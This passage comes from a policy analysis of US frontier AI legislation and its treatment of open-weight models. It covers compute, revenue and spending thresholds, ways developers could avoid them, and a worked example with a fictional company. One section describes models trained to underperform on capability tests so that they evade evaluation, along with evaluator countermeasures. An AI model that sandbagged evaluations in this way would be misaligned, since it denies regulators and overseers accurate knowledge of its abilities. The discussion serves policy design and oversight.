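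The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same problem. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A host could obey within minutes, but a developer that had published its weights could stop only its own service, and doing so would presumably count as compliance. The SAFE AI draft would raise a different problem by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A host that learns of a fault can limit its liability by repairing it, but a publisher might remain liable for as long as people ran the faulty version, unless the final text dealt with this.

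Other duties are lighter for open developers. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to protect "nonpublic model weights" from theft, an expense that ends for a model once its weights are public. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns enough to believe that one has happened. A developer that hosts its model and keeps logs will learn of more incidents than one that publishes the weights and has no logs, so it will have more to report.

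The licence may affect reporting too. The bill makes unauthorised modification of a model's weights a reportable incident. On a literal reading, if a developer's licence forbids users to remove the safeguards, every copy it learns has had them removed could be a reportable incident. Under the MIT licence, which permits any modification, none would be. The current wording therefore gives developers an incentive to drop the safety clause, though Congress presumably had theft and sabotage in mind and the regulator could clarify the rule.

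Small companies that build on open weights could also be covered. The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards a model's compute. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's published frontier model and releases the result might therefore count as a frontier developer, even if its own work took only a few hours. It could then have to produce a transparency report on a training run it knows little about.

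### How developers could escape each test

**Compute.** A company could train a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keep it internal, and distil it into a smaller one that takes 3 × 10^25. The smaller model would not be a frontier model, so the company could sell it or publish its weights without a transparency report. The FRONTIER Act would partly cover this case by requiring large developers to report every three months on the risks of using frontier models internally. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

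Some developers may fall below the threshold without trying to. With 42 billion active parameters, Meta's Muse Spark Open would have to train on about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and developers have usually reported training on tens of trillions. This is a rough estimate, because synthetic data and further training by trial and error would add to the total. If it is roughly right, a threshold that doesn't mention release still excludes one of the most important open releases of 2026.

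Training methods also become more efficient, so a given ability tends to need less compute each year. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. This would protect small developers from a regulator that keeps widening its reach, but it would also miss capable models that were cheap to train.

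**Revenue.** A laboratory can spend billions of investors' money before it sells anything. Investors valued the AI company Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. While such a company stayed in research, it would not meet California's $500 million revenue threshold, so it would not have to publish a risk framework, however powerful its models were. The bipartisan discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have exempted it entirely, because even the draft's lowest tier required $50 million in revenue.

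The July bill closed that gap only in its lowest tier. The higher tiers require both revenue and spending above a threshold, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would have to provide transparency and incident reports but would not need a framework or an audit. Requiring only one of the two would fix this, but it would also cover companies with large revenues and modest AI projects unless the revenue threshold were raised.

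A revenue test also indirectly favours open release, because publishing weights usually reduces what a developer can charge. Moonshot's recurring revenue of about $300 million in mid-2026 would put it below California's revenue threshold, despite the size of its Kimi K3 model. Meta does not benefit in this way, because its advertising income counts towards the threshold.

**Spending.** A spending test is harder for a research laboratory to avoid, but companies can dispute how much they spent. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so a laboratory that received free computing time from a cloud partner might say it had spent nothing on it. The bill also counts spending by affiliates, but it defines them as companies that control one another through an intermediary, which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting error,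 but unless it is corrected, a developer could argue that such a subsidiary's spending doesn't count.

The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation. Suppose a company with $60 million in revenue has spent $990 million on development and is considering another $20 million on safety tests. The tests would push it over $1 billion and into the tier with audits and registration. Few companies will be in exactly this position, and the bunching that economists found among American companies near an audit threshold was modest. Still, there's no good reason to discourage safety spending, and legislators could leave it out of the total.

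A test of measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about, and it doesn't depend on the developer's accounts or corporate structure. But a developer that controls what the evaluators see can distort the result. It could submit a model before the last stage of training, or without the tools that make it good at hacking. It could also train the model to do badly on questions that resemble the test. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

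Evaluators can make this harder by keeping the questions secret, retraining the model themselves to bring out hidden abilities, and checking later that the released version matches the one they tested. These steps require skilled staff and access to the weights. A secret test also leaves a developer unsure whether the law covers its next model. A workable compromise is to use compute to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which heavier duties apply. A fixed compute threshold does less damage if the regulator can also require a test of a smaller model that looks dangerous.

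### Duties that differ by release without exempting anyone

Legislators could also take into account how a model is released after deciding whom a law covers. Every developer of a sufficiently capable model would have some duties, and its other duties would depend on what the developer could still do after release.

In July 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a capability test for open and closed models alike. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have set up a federal testing programme so that officials could make decisions "on the basis of empirical testing".

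A developer that wanted to publish weights would then need further checks, because it could not correct a mistake afterwards. Evaluators would test the model with its safeguards removed and retrain it for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The law could also require the developer to offer hosted access for some months first, as several developers already do for commercial reasons. From the logs, the developer would learn what people try to do with the model while it can still withdraw it. The logs would be incomplete, since a patient attacker might wait for the weights.

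Monitoring duties would fall on whoever runs the model for other people. For a closed model this is usually the developer or its cloud partners, and for an open-weight model it is often a company such as Fireworks AI. Putting the duty on hosts covers much of the commercial use of open-weight models without requiring their developers to do monitoring they cannot do. It does not cover someone who runs a model privately. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice deals with the same limit by advising open developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

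Özcan and colleagues would go beyond separate checks and let safety evidence decide how openly a model may be released. They object to treating open-weight models as one category, noting that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others. In a tiered scheme like the one they propose, a developer could immediately publish a small model that adds nothing to existing risks. A stronger model might be available only through monitored hosting until defences improved, and one that was very good at attacking software might go only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did.

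It is hard to decide when a model may move to a more open tier. If the move is allowed once a similar model is available, one careless release lowers the standard for everyone. If defences must catch up first, somebody has to judge whether hospitals and water companies have installed their updates. Özcan and colleagues point out that at present, without such rules, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

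### One model under three designs

Brevik, a fictional American company, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It expects to earn $900 million over a year if it hosts the model and keeps the weights private. Hosting the model and also publishing the weights would be worth $860 million, including the benefits to its reputation and later models, so without any law it would keep the weights private.

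Under all three designs, a federal test costs $20 million and a 30-day review costs another $75 million in lost sales. The designs differ in when these costs apply:

- **Exempt if open:** Brevik avoids the whole $95 million if it publishes the weights.
- **Neutral:** it pays $95 million either way.
- **Release-specific:** it pays $95 million either way, plus $15 million to monitor its hosted service. Publishing the weights requires another $10 million of tests.

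The table shows how much more publishing the weights is worth than keeping them, in millions of dollars. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that publication is worth more to Brevik, at $940 million.

| Design | Publication worth $860 million | Publication worth $940 million |
|---|---|---|
| No law | −40: keeps the weights | +40: publishes |
| Exempt if open | +55: publishes untested | +135: publishes untested |
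| Neutral | −40: keeps the weights, after a test | +40: publishes, after a test |
| Release-specific | −50: keeps the weights, after a test | +30: publishes, after extra tests |

The exemption changes the decision in the middle column. In the last column, Brevik would have published the model anyway, but with the exemption it releases the model without a test. Regulators who worry only about developers switching to open release would miss this second problem, which may be the larger one in practice. A voluntary review like the August framework creates a weaker incentive than the one in this example because Brevik could decline it.

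A law that treats open and closed models alike leaves Brevik's choice unaffected only if Brevik can comply whether or not it publishes the weights. Suppose the law also required developers to withdraw a faulty model from every user, which is impossible once the weights are public, and Brevik expected $60 million in fines if it published. The $40 million advantage of publishing would become a $20 million loss, and Brevik would keep the weights private. A duty that open developers cannot meet can therefore penalize open release even if no legislator voted to do so.

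Neutral approval would also require the MONITOR Act's regulator to give a single answer for every form of release. A standard strict enough for publishing weights might block hosted services that the developer could safely supervise, while a standard suited to hosting would be too lenient for published weights. With separate decisions, the regulator could let Brevik open its service on the first day and still refuse to let it publish the weights. That flexibility seems worth more than the $10 million in extra tests.

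### Whether the checks would deter open developers

Critics expect checks of this kind to reduce the supply of open models. Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic, in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, of wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The economic part of the objection is reasonable. A developer that releases its weights gives up some of the revenue that would pay for tests, and much of the model's benefit goes to others, so it may cancel a release that would have been good for society. Researchers and start-ups that wanted the weights would bear most of that loss but have no say in the decision.

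The size of the loss depends on the threshold. A requirement that applied from 10^23 operations could stop university projects and volunteers. At 10^26, the developers are companies that have spent very large sums on training, and $10 million of extra tests would stop only those that saw little difference in value between publishing and keeping the weights. In the example, Brevik would be deterred only if publishing was worth less than $10 million more to it than keeping the weights. Responsible developers do much of this testing anyway, so the requirement would mainly add costs for their less careful competitors. If a developer abandons a release because it expects to fail the tests, the law ought to deter that release.

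Delay is a more serious worry than the price of the tests. Most new chemicals under American review in 2026 had waited more than a year, and an open model held back that long would be obsolete. Legislators could let the developer publish after a fixed period unless officials had found a specific danger, which would make the government bear the consequences of slow reviews. But an understaffed agency might then let dangerous models through by default. Developers with enough computing capacity to run a service could tolerate a somewhat longer wait if they were allowed to offer hosted access in the meantime.

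Foreign competition also limits what these checks can achieve, since Chinese developers would not face the same delays. But monitoring duties on American hosts would apply to models from any country. Checks before release are most justified when the American model is clearly more capable than every open model already available, because delaying it then withholds something people can't get elsewhere.
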